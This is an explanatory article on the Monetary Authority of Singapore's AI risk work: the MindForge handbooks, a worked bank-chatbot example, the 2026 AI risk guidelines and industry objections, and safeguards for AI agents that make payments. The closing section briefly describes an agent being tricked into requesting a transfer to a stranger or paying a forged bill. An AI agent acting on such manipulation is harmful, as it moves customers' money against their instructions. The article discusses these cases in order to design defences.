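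MAS had been working on the risks of AI since 2018, when it issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI. Between 2020 and 2023, a project called Veritas turned those principles into a method and a toolkit, according to the law firm Linklaters. MAS started Project MindForge in mid-2023 to deal with further problems brought by generative AI, such as chatbots that invent facts.

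The first phase was for banks and produced a white paper, *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, which sorted 40 risks into seven dimensions, including fairness and bias, and cyber and data security. The second phase added insurance, asset management and other kinds of AI, including agents. Yeo (2026), in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*, described the three documents from the second phase: a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies. The executive handbook had already appeared in November 2025.

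### Applying the handbook to a chatbot

The operational handbook has four parts containing 17 "considerations", each with suggested practices, according to *From principles to practice* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. To see how the parts fit together, suppose a bank plans a chatbot that answers customers' questions about accounts and cards, using a language model rented from a technology company.

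The bank begins with scope and oversight. Its board and senior management decide how much AI risk to accept and make someone answerable for the chatbot. Otherwise, the card department could blame the IT department for a wrong answer, and the IT department could blame the supplier.

To manage the risks, the bank next enters the chatbot in an inventory of all its AI and rates how serious the chatbot's risks are. MAS's draft guidelines, which the handbook follows, base this rating on how much harm a failure could do, how complex the technology and its data are, and how much the bank relies on the system without human checks. A wrong answer about opening hours does little harm, but a customer who gets wrong instructions for blocking a stolen card could lose money. The technology is complex, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different days. The bank also relies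 heavily on the chatbot, because no employee reads its answers before customers do. That reliance would be greater if the chatbot could also block cards or make payments itself.

The rating determines how much the bank does under the third part, which covers the life cycle of an AI system from planning to retirement. Before launch, the bank would check that the chatbot draws on current fees and terms, test it with awkward questions, and see whether customers who write in Malay or Singlish get worse answers. It would ask how the supplier had dealt with the model's known risks, and give customers a way to reach an employee. After launch, it would monitor the answers and repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model. It would also keep records that let an independent reviewer retrace the work.

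In the last part, "enablers", the bank makes sure it has the people and infrastructure for all this. It needs staff who can judge the test results and a way to keep serving customers when the supplier has an outage.

As Hogan Lovells describes them, these steps set no common limit on errors, so each bank decides how many wrong answers are too many. This is hard to avoid, because a tolerable error rate for questions about opening hours would be far too high for questions about stolen cards. But it means two banks could both follow the handbook and launch chatbots of very different quality.

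The case studies, from DBS, the private bank Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm, might help a firm set its own standard. DBS tracks all its AI models in a central repository. It also described the safeguards for CodeBuddy, a generative AI assistant for its own programmers, which include human oversight, strict data controls and a staged launch. These examples are useful for another large bank, but a small payments firm has fewer people to run such a system. A coding assistant whose output programmers review is also an easier case than a chatbot for the public.

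The consortium also included companies that sell AI and related services. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge* lists Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the members. These companies know better than most banks how their systems fail, but they also have an interest in how closely banks scrutinise their suppliers. There is no evidence that they weakened the text.

Gay called the toolkit "a major step forward in our journey" towards responsible AI in finance and said MAS was committed to strengthening AI governance and risk management across the industry. He described BuildFin.ai, the initiative for problems that firms share, as a foundation for the next phase of the work. MAS planned to set up an AI risk management workgroup there, in which MindForge members and other practitioners would write further resources, exchange experience and develop ways to manage newer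 technology such as AI agents. The release gives no deadline for these plans.

### The MAS AI risk guidelines

The handbook is voluntary and comes from the industry, whereas the MAS AI risk guidelines set out what supervisors expect. MAS consulted on a draft of the guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The draft built on a 2024 MAS review of how key banks used AI, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). The handbook's four parts match the draft's, and MAS said there would be periodic updates to keep the handbook in line with its expectations. Firms can therefore use the handbook to meet the guidelines, or meet them in another way.

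The guidelines are not binding law either. A firm that departs from them commits no offence, although MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses how risky the firm is. Hogan Lovells thought the two documents made it more likely that MAS would examine AI governance in its routine inspections. A bank that had ignored both documents would then have to explain why.

The most detailed public criticism of the draft came from ASIFMA (2026), an association of about 150 banks, asset managers and other financial firms in Asia. It supported MAS's general approach but thought the draft's scope was too broad, since even a low-impact internal tool might need full AI governance. It also opposed a proposal that firms with material AI risk set up a dedicated committee, because most already had risk committees that could do the job.

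ASIFMA also warned against using complexity as a main measure of risk. A simple formula that decides who gets a loan can indeed do more harm than an elaborate model that summarises meeting notes. But complexity makes errors harder to find, which is a good reason to count it as one of three factors, as the draft did.

A more consequential objection concerned suppliers. A bank may buy an AI tool directly, as with the chatbot, or hire a company that uses AI in its own work, such as a debt collector whose staff draft letters with it. ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to focus on AI that firms buy, because so many suppliers now use AI that a bank could hardly apply the full set of controls to all of them.

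MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026 and did not accept this limit. CNA reported that firms are also accountable for AI that third parties operate, which seems to cover the debt collector as well as the chatbot. This protects customers, who can be misled by a supplier's letter as easily as by the bank's own, but the bank may have little power to inspect a supplier's software. The guidelines also expect firms to act in proportion to the risk, and how much work the rule on third parties creates will depend on how supervisors apply that expectation.

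MAS gave firms more time than the single 12-month transition period proposed in the draft. Under the final text, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities by 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The final text still covers all financial institutions and all forms of AI.

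The order makes sense because a bank has to know what AI it uses before it can test it properly. It also means a bank could list its chatbot in the inventory by late 2027, rate it high-risk, and still have a year to put the matching controls in place. The draft included controls on third-party AI among the life-cycle controls, for which firms now have until 2028. In the meantime, MAS's existing guidelines on technology risk and outsourcing apply, and the handbook already describes what the missing controls could look like.

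The guidelines cover AI agents, but MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). ASIFMA had complained that the draft still relied on assumptions from older machine learning. For instance, it was unclear whether a bank running 50 agents on one underlying system should list them in its inventory as one entry or 50. One entry would hide the differences between an agent that drafts emails and one that approves refunds, while 50 entries could become unmanageable if staff create new agents every week.

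The guidelines cover AI that firms and their suppliers use. In July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore had also formed a taskforce on the cyber and technology risks of the most advanced AI models. These models can threaten a bank even if it doesn't use them.

No public source shows that Gay helped write or issue the guidelines. When the draft came out, Fintech News Singapore quoted Ho Hern Shin, the deputy managing director in charge of supervision, who said the proposals gave firms "clear supervisory expectations". Ho appears to have spoken for the supervisors' guidelines and Gay for the industry's handbook.

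ASIFMA, however, addressed its letter to Alan Lim, whose AI office is probably part of Gay's group. If so, the group may have helped handle the consultation, and Gay, as Lim's superior, may have had some influence on the final text. But ASIFMA could have written to Lim because he was its usual contact on AI. The letter does not mention Gay.

### Talks in London and at the Point Zero Forum

Gay presented risk management as one part of a wider plan when he spoke in London during UK FinTech Week in 2026. The only detailed account is by the training company CFTE, which paraphrased him throughout, so the wording may be CFTE's. The account does not give the day of the talk.

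According to CFTE, Singapore's approach has four pillars. Adoption means helping firms find and introduce suitable AI tools, as PathFin.ai is meant to do. Capability means expertise and centres of knowledge that firms can turn to. Governance means practical, industry-led frameworks for managing risk and deciding who is accountable. Talent means retraining staff as AI changes their jobs. International collaboration, such as MAS's recent partnership with the FCA, supports all four.

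According to the same account, firms keep projects at the pilot stage partly because they are uncertain about governance standards. If so, a handbook on risk can speed up adoption, much as Chia had argued about strong controls. The argument is convenient for an authority that both promotes and supervises finance, because it makes the two tasks look like one. It probably holds for a chatbot that only needs better testing, but it does not hold for a project that a bank should abandon, where good risk management means less adoption.

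CFTE gives no figures on how many firms are stuck for this reason. Cost, old computer systems and poor data could be just as important, and a shared handbook would do little about them. CFTE also sells courses in digital finance, so it has a commercial interest in stressing capability and talent.

Point Zero Forum also lists Gay as a speaker at *Governing AI Agents in Financial Services*, a session for regulators. According to its description, the session was about who is responsible when AI agents trade, approve credit and move funds on their own. Gay had already answered part of this question for PathFin.ai, where he held each firm responsible for the tools it uses. The forum's page doesn't record his remarks, so it is unclear whether he would say the same of an agent that belongs to a customer. The page also gives no date, but it lists him as Chief FinTech Officer, so the session took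 place in or after February 2025 if he already had the full title.

### AI agents that move money

In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper on safeguards for AI agents, which they had developed under BuildFin.ai, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026).

The Future of Finance Institute, which MAS announced in June, was operating by November. It aims to speed up the adoption of new financial technology, starting with AI, according to MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026).

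The government then set priorities for AI in finance. In *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, delivered at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 18 November 2026, Gan (2026) announced three National AI Missions for financial services: preventing financial crime, financing small and medium-sized businesses, and making transactions by AI agents safe. MAS and the institute jointly announced initiatives to support the missions (MAS, 2026).

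The missions overlap. Criminals could use AI agents to move stolen money through many accounts within minutes, so a bank that lets agents make payments also needs faster ways to spot crime.

Gay has no documented role in the institute or the missions, though both are close to his group's field and he was apparently still in his post at the time. The latest dated evidence that he held the post is his speaker profile for the Global Inclusive Growth Summit in November 2026. His last dated public statement on managing AI risk as Chief FinTech Officer was about the MindForge toolkit, in March.

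Chia spoke for MAS on agents the day after Gan's speech. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (2026) reports that he warned consumers against sharing login details with agents because there were not yet enough safeguards to ensure that agents act safely and within their users' instructions.

Sharing a password is a poor way to delegate a task to an AI agent. A customer who wants an agent to pay the electricity bill has to give it access to everything else the login opens, perhaps including savings and the list of payees. The bank may see only a normal login and be unable to tell the agent from the customer or a thief.

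MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol to close this gap. Banks would verify an agent before it carries out a transaction and find out what the customer has authorised it to do and how far its access extends, according to CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026). A customer might, for example, let an agent pay existing utility companies up to S$300 a month but not add a new payee. The bank could then refuse a transfer of S$5,000 to a stranger, even if someone had tricked the agent into requesting it.

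Limits of this kind reduce the damage an agent can do but do not improve its judgement. An agent could still pay a forged electricity bill for S$250, and the bank would see a verified agent acting within its authority. The customer, the bank and the company that made the agent could each reasonably argue that one of the others should bear the loss. MAS will have to settle who is liable in such cases before it can reasonably withdraw Chia's warning.
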